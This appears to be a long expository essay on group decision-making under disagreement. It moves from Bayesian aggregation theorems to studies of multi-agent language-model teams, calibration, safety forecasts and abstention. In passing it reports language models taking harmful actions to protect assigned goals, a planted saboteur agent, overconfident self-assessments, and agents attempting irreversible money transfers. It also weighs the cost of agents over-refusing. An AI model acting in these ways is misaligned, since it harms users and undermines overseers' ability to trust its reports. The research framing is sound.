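In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) looked for a rule that would work without shared probabilities. The group's beliefs could depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. If all members held the same belief, the group had to hold it too. The group's choices also had to be Pareto optimal. The only rules for combining beliefs that met all these conditions were dictatorial, meaning that the group adopts one member's beliefs.

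Plans that affect only one agent show why the disagreement causes a problem. Suppose a plan gives agent 1 a gain of 1 if the event happens and a loss of 3 if not, and doesn't affect agent 2. Agent 1 expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and wants the plan, and agent 2 has no objection, so the group should accept it. If the group's own probability for the event is *q*, it accepts only when *q* − 3(1 − *q*) is positive, so *q* must be above 0.75. A matching plan could give agent 2 a gain of 1 if the event doesn't happen and a loss of 3 if it does. Agent 2 also expects 0.2, but the group can accept this plan only if *q* is below 0.25, so no value of *q* lets it accept both plans.

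No value of *q* meets both demands. The group can avoid this conflict only by giving one agent's interests no weight and using the other agent's probability. Mongin (1995) proves general results of this kind in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*. Under weak versions of the unanimity condition and some technical restrictions, only dictatorial rules satisfy the requirements. No rule satisfies them under the strong version used in this example.

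The conflict disappears if the agents share their probabilities, because Harsanyi's theorem then applies. It also disappears if they share their values, because no plan can then benefit one without benefiting the other, and any *q* between 0.2 and 0.8 is consistent with everything they agree on. In the working-paper version, Mongin (1993) also found exceptions when some members' utilities or probabilities are combinations of the others'.

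Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* considers an insurer who asks a panel of experts which new policy to sell. The insurer wants to follow the experts whenever they all agree and to rank the policies consistently by expected utility. These requirements can conflict, but Mongin thinks both are natural and that giving up either is a real loss. He therefore tries a looser theory in which the value of an outcome can depend on which event occurs. In the loosest version, the conflict disappears, but the insurer's ranking no longer determines the insurer's probabilities.

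A simple rule of this loose kind adds up the members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own probabilities. The rule respects every unanimous preference, but it gives the opening plan a score of 5.6 + 5.6 = 11.2, even though the plan always loses 2.

### Ignoring some unanimous preferences

Gilboa and colleagues think the unanimity condition is at fault. They would apply it only to plans whose outcome probabilities every member accepts, such as bets on a fair coin. They prove that a group meets this restricted condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. Ensuring that no weight is negative and that no member is a dictator requires further conditions.

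A condition about agreed probabilities also determines what the group should believe when its members disagree. The proof begins with an event that every member thinks has a probability of one half. Every member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group has to be indifferent as well, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this link between the members' probabilities and the group's to all events.

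With equal weights, the group in the opening example gives the event a probability of 0.5. Each agent's expected payoff is then −1, and the group rejects the plan. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the gentlemen's agreement is no reason for society to approve the duel, not that the duel is wrong. This seems right for a machine that makes decisions for a group, but more debatable when two adults want to bet their own money.

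The restricted condition can still support bad agreements. Dietrich (2021) notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that members may agree on one probability because they hold conflicting beliefs about something else. For example, two engineers might both think a bridge has a 10% chance of failing, one because of rust and the other because of floods.

Members may also agree only because each has different private information, a problem that *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls "complementary ignorance". Suppose that under a plan, two robots each gain 11 if two valves are in different positions and lose 10 if the positions match. One robot has seen that the left valve is open, and the other has seen that the right valve is open. Each assigns a probability of one half to the other valve being open, so each expects to gain 0.5. Both therefore favour the plan, although both valves are open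 and each robot will lose 10. Averaging their probabilities of a match doesn't help, because both are one half, so the robots have to tell each other what they saw.

Letting members be unsure of their own probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies members who each consider a whole set of probabilities plausible. In most cases, its version of the unanimity condition still makes one member a dictator over the group's values, even when all members have the same set. A weaker version allows new rules under which the group keeps every combination of the members' plausible probabilities.

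### Pooling the probabilities first

A designer could also decide what the group should believe separately from how it should weigh its members' utilities. According to *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), the first is a question about knowledge and the second is a question of ethics, and one theorem need not answer both. The group could first pool its members' probabilities and then use the result to calculate expected utility.

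Dietrich compares two ways to pool. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Geometric pooling raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

$$P_G(s) \propto \prod_i P_i(s)^{w_i}$$

The difference matters when the group learns something. In Dietrich's version of the duel, there are three possibilities: the first gentleman is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first gentleman gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The first still values death at −5, but the second doesn't mind dying and values it at 0. The average utility is therefore 0.5 if the first wins and −2 if the second wins. Both men then learn that the second has no better weapon. The group's expected utility for the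 duel is:

| Pooling rule | Before the news | After, if each man updates and the group then pools | After, if the group updates its pooled probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.75 | −0.19 | 0.08 |
| Geometric | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under linear pooling, the group's decision about the duel depends on whether it pools before or after the news, so someone who controls when information arrives could manipulate the decision. Under geometric pooling, the order makes no difference. Dietrich proves that, with more than two possibilities, only geometric pooling combined with a weighted sum of utilities lets a group rank plans by expected utility and update consistently. The proof assumes a continuity condition and a very weak unanimity condition, which applies only when the members agree about the probability of every event.

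Geometric pooling is consistent, but it can give a much lower estimate of a rare harm than linear pooling does. Suppose one robot thinks a plan has a 4% chance of injuring somebody and another thinks the chance is 0.01%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives about 2% and geometric pooling about 0.2%. If an injury reduces utility by 1,000 points, the risk lowers the plan's expected utility by about 20 points under linear pooling and 2 under geometric pooling. A member who is certain that no injury can happen also makes the geometric result zero, whatever the others think. Neither rule can correct an error that all the members share.

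### Letting the weights shift

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps unanimity and gives up the single group probability. He considers two owners who share a machine and know each other's beliefs, but still disagree. They want a Pareto-optimal policy for the machine, as judged before it starts work. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights $w_j$, the machine always chooses an action *a* that maximises

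$$\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o)\,E_j[U_j \mid o, a]$$

Here *o* is everything the machine has observed so far, and $P_j(o)$ is the probability owner *j*'s beliefs assigned to those observations, given the machine's actions. $E_j$ is the expected value calculated from owner *j*'s beliefs. An owner whose predictions prove right therefore gains influence over what the machine does next. If the owners have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

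In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They start with weights of 0.5 each, and the robot sees red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. The robot's options now score as follows:

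| Weights | Alice gets the cake | Each gets half | Bob gets the cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 each | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Shifted to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob | 27 | 20 | 3 |

With shifting weights, Alice gets the whole cake. If the robot had seen green, Bob would have got it. Before the robot looks, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an equal split. No fixed weights let both of them expect 27. If a second cake also looks red and their predictions haven't changed, Alice's weight rises to almost 0.99.

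Critch describes the policy as a way of settling bets between the owners. The policy has the same flaw as the opening plan. Whatever colour the robot sees, one owner gets 30 and the other gets nothing, so the total is 30 instead of the 40 they would have got by sharing. Both owners prefer this beforehand only because at least one of them has badly misjudged the chance of red.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the method on a small simulated grid. One owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five failed. When every move did in fact work, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success had multiplied the second owner's relative weight by 0.8, which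 left it at about a sixth of its starting value.

When the agent ran the same policy in a world where moves could fail, its first move failed. The first owner had assigned failure a probability of zero, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who has lost influence may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell (2017) similarly point out in *Servant of Many Masters* that contracts can settle such bets only if the losers honour them afterwards.

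In the NeurIPS reviews (2018), a reviewer for the conference where the grid experiment appeared doubts that people would accept such a policy, because they often prefer a fair plan to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. Being wrong about ice is a good reason to trust a person's next prediction less, but the rule also gives less weight to everything that person wants, even though their interests are no less important. The reviewer also doubts that owners could or would state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

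Critch accepts that Pareto optimality isn't enough, since a policy that serves one owner and ignores the other can satisfy it. The owners would still have to bargain over the starting weights, and they might lie about their beliefs or their alternatives to get a better deal.

The rule can also reduce a cautious member's influence before an accident. Suppose a cautious owner thinks each trip by a shared vehicle has a 1% chance of an accident, while a confident owner thinks the chance is 0.01%. If they start with equal weights and keep their estimates, 100 safe trips reduce the cautious owner's weight from 0.50 to 0.27. Even if the cautious owner were right, there would be a 37% chance of that many safe trips. An accident would then multiply the cautious owner's weight relative to the confident owner's by 100, but the vehicle's decisions just before the accident would have given the cautious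 owner's interests less weight.

### Language-model teams that averaged away their expert

Language models working on the same question usually have the same goal, so the impossibility results don't apply to them. They still have to decide how much weight to give each member's opinion. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams give enough weight to the member who knows most. Four models answered separately, discussed the problem for four rounds, and then voted.

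Three of the tasks came from research on human groups. In two of them, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranked four candidates for student president. One member received the expert information. The scores below add up how far each item was from its correct position, so lower is better:

| Task | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert was | Team told | Team of four experts |
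|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Four experts who talked did about as well as one expert alone (last column), which rules out the simplest explanation, that discussion itself causes mistakes. Telling the team who the expert was barely helped on the two survival tasks, even though members were instructed to adopt the expert's whole ranking, change it only for a specific reason and avoid averaging.

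The transcripts suggest that compromise is the reason. In one Moon discussion, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the crew was on the sunlit side and spacesuits control temperature. Another member praised these points and then proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and president tasks, teams that compromised more had larger errors, and teams whose members deferred to the expert had smaller ones. The pattern on the sea task was too weak to rule out chance. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable is partly responsible, but they didn't compare these models with versions without that training.

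They also tested teams of stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Here the expert could change with every question:

| Benchmark | Best single member | Team not told who the expert was | Team told | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
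| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report losses of 6.3% to 41.1% relative to the last column. These figures are for teams that did not know who the expert was, although the paper's abstract and conclusion attribute them to teams that did. For teams that knew, the same calculation gives losses of about 4% to 24%. The last column is also a very demanding standard, because it counts a question as solved even if three members were wrong and the fourth guessed correctly.

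The teams look better when compared with their best single member. Uninformed teams came within two points of that member on four benchmarks and fell well behind only on MATH-500. Informed teams beat the best member on four of the five, though with 100 questions the smaller differences could be due to chance. Outside an experiment, nobody can usually tell a team which member is most likely to be right about each question. The benchmark results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The survival tasks give much stronger evidence that teams dilute expertise.

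Better instructions recovered part of the loss. Pappu and colleagues used GEPA, the prompt-rewriting program from Malenfant's experiments, to search for wording that would make teams use their expert. On the Moon task, the new wording reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone scored 13.6 in that test, so this closed about two-thirds of the gap. The new instruction was to copy the expert exactly, so a team that follows it runs four models to produce an answer the expert could give alone.

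Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight and found that larger teams diluted the expert's knowledge more. The gap between team and expert grew with size on all three ranking tasks. But compromise also protected teams against sabotage. In a separate test without an expert, they gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, and the results hardly suffered. A team told to copy one member exactly would probably lose this protection if that member were the saboteur, though they did not test this.

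## Ranking behaviours with uncertain estimates of rare harm

A group whose members agree on a probability can still be wrong about it. This matters most when the harm is rare and severe, because a tiny error in the probability can then reverse the ranking. Suppose ten software agents maintain a company's servers. They can apply each routine change straight away or wait for a person to review it. Applying it straight away saves time worth 1, but occasionally a change destroys customer records, which costs 10,000. Waiting is worth 0. (All the figures about these ten agents are illustrative.)

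### The break-even probability

If a change destroys records with probability *p*, applying it has an expected utility of 1 − 10,000*p*. This is positive only when *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the break-even probability. In general, for a gain *G* and a harm *H*,

$$p^* = \frac{G}{H}$$

(If the harm also wipes out the gain, the break-even probability is *G*/(*G* + *H*), which here is 1 in 10,001.)

At half the break-even probability, the agents gain 0.5 per change on average, and at twice the break-even probability they lose 1. Telling these cases apart takes many trials. If each trial does harm with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the break-even probability of 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 trials, so the agents need about 30,000 harm-free trials to be 95% confident that they are below break-even.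 If one trial does harm, they need about 47,000 in total. At 100 changes a day, 30,000 trials take ten months. If the true probability is exactly 1 in 10,000, the agents will destroy records three times on average during those trials, so they should practise on copies.

Expected utility by itself requires less than 95% confidence, because it depends only on the average of the probabilities that the agents consider possible. If they start by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, their estimate after *n* harm-free trials is 1/(*n* + 2), which reaches 1 in 10,000 after 9,998 trials. But the number of trials needed depends on the starting belief, and agents with a more optimistic one could justify acting without any trials.

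Ordinary software testing falls far short of these numbers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write 69 programs to one specification for a system that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Forty-eight of the programs passed all 200 test cases. When run on a million random inputs, those 48 failed on an average of 387 each, nearly four times the break-even rate in the server example. A program with that failure rate would pass 200 tests 93% of the time. Passing them supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.5%.

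### The best-looking of ten options

Suppose the agents have ten methods for applying a change and pick the one that looks safest. All ten destroy records with probability 2 in 10,000, so each has an expected utility of −1. The agents' estimates of this probability are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 in 10,000. The lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value, which puts it at 0.46 in 10,000. The chosen method therefore appears to have an expected utility of 0.54 on average, although its true expected utility is −1.

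*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It occurs even when every estimate is unbiased, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose error happens to be favourable. The effect grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 2.5 with a hundred.

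The effect weakens when some options are better than others. In Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, the expected disappointment with three options is 0.85 when their true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. A simulation error had made the original figures for the three unequal cases much too low, at 0.22, 0.05 and 0.00.

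Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards what the agents would have expected beforehand. If errors and true values both follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{p} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - m)$$

where *x* is the raw estimate, *m* is the prior average, τ is how much the true values vary between options, and σ is the size of the random error. Suppose the agents expect an average of 2 in 10,000 with a spread of 0.5. Two of their methods then come out as follows, in chances per 10,000:

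| Method | Raw estimate | Random error | Weight on the raw estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly tested | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.70 |
| Heavily tested | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

The lightly tested method looks safer before the correction, but after it only the heavily tested one stays below the break-even probability of 1. If both methods had the same random error, the correction would not change their order, only whether the higher-ranked method was good enough to use.

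The agents also need values for *m* and τ. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar paper a year later. Such an analysis can estimate the prior from the whole group of options. It works well when the options have a track record, but the agents can learn very little about how much risk differs among ten methods that have never yet done harm. A fresh set of trials on the winning method alone avoids the need for a prior, but it requires another 30,000 trials.

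### Ten agents with one weakness

If ten agents each fail 1% of the time and fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096). If all their failures have one shared cause, such as a flaw in a model they all use, the chance of any failure is only 1%, but then all ten fail together. The expected number of failures is 0.1 in both cases, so the expected utility is the same when each failure does separate damage.

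When agents check each other's work, adding checkers reduces risk less if their misses share a cause. Suppose 1% of changes are dangerous and an agent that checks a dangerous change misses the danger 1% of the time. With one checker, the risk that a change is dangerous and goes undetected is 1 in 10,000, which is the break-even probability. Adding another checker whose misses are independent lowers the risk to 1 in a million. If all the checkers miss the same changes, the risk stays at 1 in 10,000 however many the team adds. Their agreement then looks like independent confirmation, a danger that *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes for teams built on a single language model.

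The 48 interceptor programs show that real agents' failures can be far from independent. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, while independent failures would have produced about 115 cases. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. They also took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. This lowered the average from 387 failures per million to 131, whereas independent failures would have brought it below 1. Voting was still worthwhile, since about 68% of the groups never failed, but the average failure rate remained just above the server example's break-even rate of 100 per million. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result by Nogueira and colleagues, in which a vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent.

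Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, express the loss as an effective number of agents. If *N* agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Copies of one small model, answering questions with two options, had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were worth 1.4 independent agents. A thousand copies would still be worth only 1.4. When ten copies traded in a simulated prediction market, their joint answer was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. Across four different small models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth 2.2. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a loss of accuracy.

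Buying models from several companies may help less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make similar mistakes. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, but its measure exaggerates the problem. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any misconception.

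Dependence also reduces the value of test results. If ten copies of an agent each handle the same 3,000 test changes without harm, the log contains 30,000 clean trials. But if the copies always fail together, those trials provide only as much evidence as 3,000 trials of one copy, enough to support a probability of harm below 1 in 1,000.

### When the conditions change

Even 30,000 independent trials support an estimate only for conditions like those tested. Suppose the agents' true risk is 0.5 in 10,000, well below break-even. The company then moves 1% of its servers to a new database, on which one change in 100 destroys records. The overall risk becomes 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 1.5 in 10,000, so applying changes without review now loses value on average.

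Language models' behaviour can vary much more than this between settings. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports a 45% rate of harmful actions in one test environment, and its figures for two others imply rates of about 25% and 3%. A designer who had tested only in the environment with the lowest rate would have underestimated the highest rate by a factor of about sixteen.

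Agents can change the conditions that determine how risky an action is. In an example from *JANUS* (2026), an agent sets up graphics software that works with one version of a driver, and later plans to install a newer version for a different job. Installing a driver is usually harmless, so an estimate based on the action alone would miss the risk that the agent's earlier work created.

Other agents' behaviour can change too. When Begin and colleagues had ten agents debate their answers, the group was right 74% of the time with one malicious member, 67% with five and 44% with nine, which is worse than a coin toss. People may also become less careful once a system has a good record. If the person who reviews the server changes starts to skim and misses 10% of dangerous changes instead of 1%, the risk after review rises from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, but the record that led them to relax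 doesn't show this increase. More simulation can't fully solve this, since even the encounter models behind ACAS X left out parallel landings.

### How well language models predict their own success

An agent could avoid some of these errors if it knew which of its own actions were likely to go wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether language models can predict their own success by offering them contracts to write short programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1, so the break-even probability of success was 50%. Each model saw 512 different sequences of nine contracts, and had to state its chance of success on each contract before accepting or declining it. It could do half the tasks. A model that accepted every contract would therefore make nothing on average, while one that predicted every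 outcome correctly would average 50 cents per contract offered.

Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after repeated failures. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and made substantially more money, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made roughly nothing. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose approximately rationally given their stated probabilities, and that their poor decisions came from inaccurate estimates.

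They support this with the finding that a fixed confidence threshold at each level of wealth predicted most of a model's decisions. This shows that the models used their stated probabilities, so better probabilities would probably lead to better choices. They also calculated a utility function from the thresholds and noted that more money always had higher utility, but this is uninformative because their formula guarantees it for any threshold between 0 and 1.

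Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested longer jobs. Three models each attempted 100 difficult coding tasks, and a second copy of the model then read the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. *Last Step Matters* (2026) collected estimates during long tasks, and *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) collected them for answers to research questions. The averages were:

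| Test | Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished code (Kaddour and colleagues) | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Finished code | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Finished code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Halfway through long tasks (*Last Step Matters*) | All runs | 77% | 31% |
| Research questions, answers given with at least 90% confidence (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 82% |

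Newer models err in different directions. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the research questions when the evidence was easy to find, and mildly overconfident when irrelevant material hid it. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own scores on programming tasks by an average of 20 percentage points, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10. Small models tend to be worse calibrated. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports gaps between predicted and actual success of 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 to 41 points for Qwen3.5-9B.

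A constant error in a model's estimates is easy to correct. If a model is reliably right 82% of the time when it estimates 98%, a designer can replace 98% with 82%. It is much harder to correct the estimates of a model that can't distinguish its successes from its failures. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' test gave the success the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking them to look for bugs raised this to 57% for Gemini and 64% for Claude but didn't help GPT, and it increased the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. Training can also help. An agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) learned from rewards to predict which tasks it would fail, but it still couldn't predict which attempts at a task would fail.

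Kaddour and colleagues also found that the models shared errors. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those predictions were right.

These tests involve success rates of tens of percent, so 100 tasks are enough to expose a large error in a model's estimate. But 100 tasks would provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of a model's estimate that the chance of destroying records is 1 in 10,000.

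### Predicting harm

A model can be bad at predicting success and still be useful if it recognises dangerous actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had seven language models forecast whether steps in recorded jobs would break a safety rule. Accuracy was often high even though the models missed many of the risky steps, which can easily happen when harm is rare. At the break-even rate, a program that labelled every server change safe would be wrong only once in 10,000 changes, but it would miss every disaster. Several models also missed more risky steps when predicting further ahead.

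The researchers then used the forecasts to control agents in simulated office work. An agent could not take an action that the forecast judged too risky and had to propose another. On scales from 0 to 100, the results were:

| Agent's model | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, forecasts can block | Tasks, no forecasts | Tasks, forecasts can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
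| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Safety improved for all four models, but they had to process 6.3 times as much text on average. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and safe rose for Gemini and fell for the other three. When agents could consult the forecasts but were free to ignore them, safety in office tasks fell for two models and rose slightly for the other two.

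When Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecast's explanation with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose by 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. They take this as a sign that the gains don't depend on what the forecast contains. But the replacement kept the forecast's verdict on whether the action was risky, so the system still blocked the same kinds of action. Reversing the verdicts is a better test. With the verdicts reversed, task completion fell to 13.7 and safety reached 90.1, the highest of all, because an agent that does hardly any of its work breaks few rules, like the rescue robots that stay outside.

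### Leaving a margin

To allow for these errors, the agents could act only when their estimate is far below the break-even probability. With a tenfold margin, they would apply a change without review only if the estimated risk was below 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 harm-free trials to support at 95% confidence. They would also turn down some good behaviours. If the true risk is 1 in 20,000, they give up an average gain of 0.5 per change, or 5,000 over 10,000 changes.

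A fixed margin does not change with the quality of the evidence. One alternative is to require 95% confidence, so that the margin shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the agents will choose among ten methods, they need 99.5% confidence in each to be 95% confident in whichever they choose. This takes about 53,000 trials without harm per method instead of 30,000.

*Dual-Frontier* (2026) uses a more general rule for agents that rely on a model's predictions. The rule subtracts two allowances from the predicted benefit, one for errors in the model and one for having only a limited number of predictions, and lets the agent act if the remainder is positive. If the predicted benefit is 0.5 and the allowances are 0.3 and 0.4, the remainder is −0.2, so the agent should not act. The allowance for model error comes from past cases with known results, so the rule, like conditional value at risk, becomes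 unreliable when conditions change.

### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler, two of the economists behind the example of the duel, proposed another approach in 1989. An agent that can't settle on one probability keeps a set *C* of plausible ones and chooses the action

$$\max_a \min_{P \in C} E_P[U(a)]$$

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule calculates each action's expected utility under every probability in the set and judges the action by the lowest. Suppose the server agents think the risk of a change is between 0.2 and 1.5 in 10,000, which makes applying it worth between 0.8 and −0.5. The rule uses −0.5, so the agents would wait, although they would apply the change if they used the midpoint of the risk range, where it is worth 0.15.

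When waiting is harmless, the worst-case rule gives the same result as requiring confidence that the risk is below the break-even point, if the set is the confidence interval. The two rules can differ when waiting is also risky. Suppose the change is a security update, and delaying it has a probability between 0 and 3 in 10,000 of leading to a break-in with a loss of 10,000. Waiting is then worth between 0 and −3. The confidence requirement would still block the update, because the update's own risk might be above break-even. The worst-case rule would allow it, because the worst case is −0.5 for updating and −3 for waiting. Updating seems the better choice.

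The ranking depends heavily on which probabilities are in the set. If the agents include every probability from 0 to 1, the rule ranks behaviours by their guaranteed payoff, and the agents will refuse any action that could do more damage than waiting could. If they leave out the true probability, the rule offers no protection from it. The approach is most useful when the set has a principled basis, such as test results or the estimates of several experts.

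### Asking or stopping when unsure

The option to ask a person lowers the break-even point. Suppose a quick review reduces utility by 0.3 and catches every dangerous change. Asking is then worth 0.7, so the agents should act alone only when 1 − 10,000*p* is above 0.7, which requires *p* to be below 3 in 100,000. They would need about 100,000 harm-free trials to support that. Agents need more evidence to justify skipping a review when the review reduces utility only slightly.

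Reviews should also depend on the size of the possible harm, as Friday's wrongly cancelled meetings showed. *CASEL* (2026) gives the example of two actions with the same 20% chance of error: a search the agent can repeat and a money transfer nobody can reverse.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language agents become safer if they can quit. It ran 12 models through 144 simulated scenarios with incomplete instructions. In one, the agent is told to move a user's entire Bitcoin balance to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Each model worked under three sets of instructions: standard ones, ones that said only that it could quit, and ones that said it must quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

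The bare option raised safety by an average of 0.17, and the explicit instructions raised it by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 with the explicit instructions, but the effects varied widely:

| Model, explicit instructions | Scenarios in which it quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
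| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 understates the loss for the models that used quitting, because several open models hardly ever quit and became slightly more helpful. For the six proprietary models alone, helpfulness fell by 0.10 and safety rose by 0.64. That is still a very good trade-off for a few sentences of instructions. But all the scenarios were risky and ambiguous, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

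*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both how often agents act when they should decline and how often they decline when they should act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in which one version is safe to carry out and the other has a single added problem, such as conflicting evidence or a missing tool. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it does the safe version and declines the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the safe versions and 59.1% of the versions they should have declined.

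The models were also no more careful when their actions could change something, such as by sending money or deleting files. They correctly held back on 58.5% of these tasks and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. An agent maximising expected utility would have a much lower threshold for stopping on the first kind of task. When a problem appeared during a task, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already seen it in a tool's output. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

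Bonagiri and colleagues tested single agents, as did Liu and colleagues, but quitting causes more problems in a team. If a job needs all ten server agents and each quits unnecessarily 5% of the time, independently of the others, the team finishes only 60% of its jobs. An agent can also do harm by quitting halfway, for example if it has taken a database offline and a teammate is waiting for it to bring up the new one. A team would need rules about who takes over and which steps to undo, and neither experiment tested such rules.
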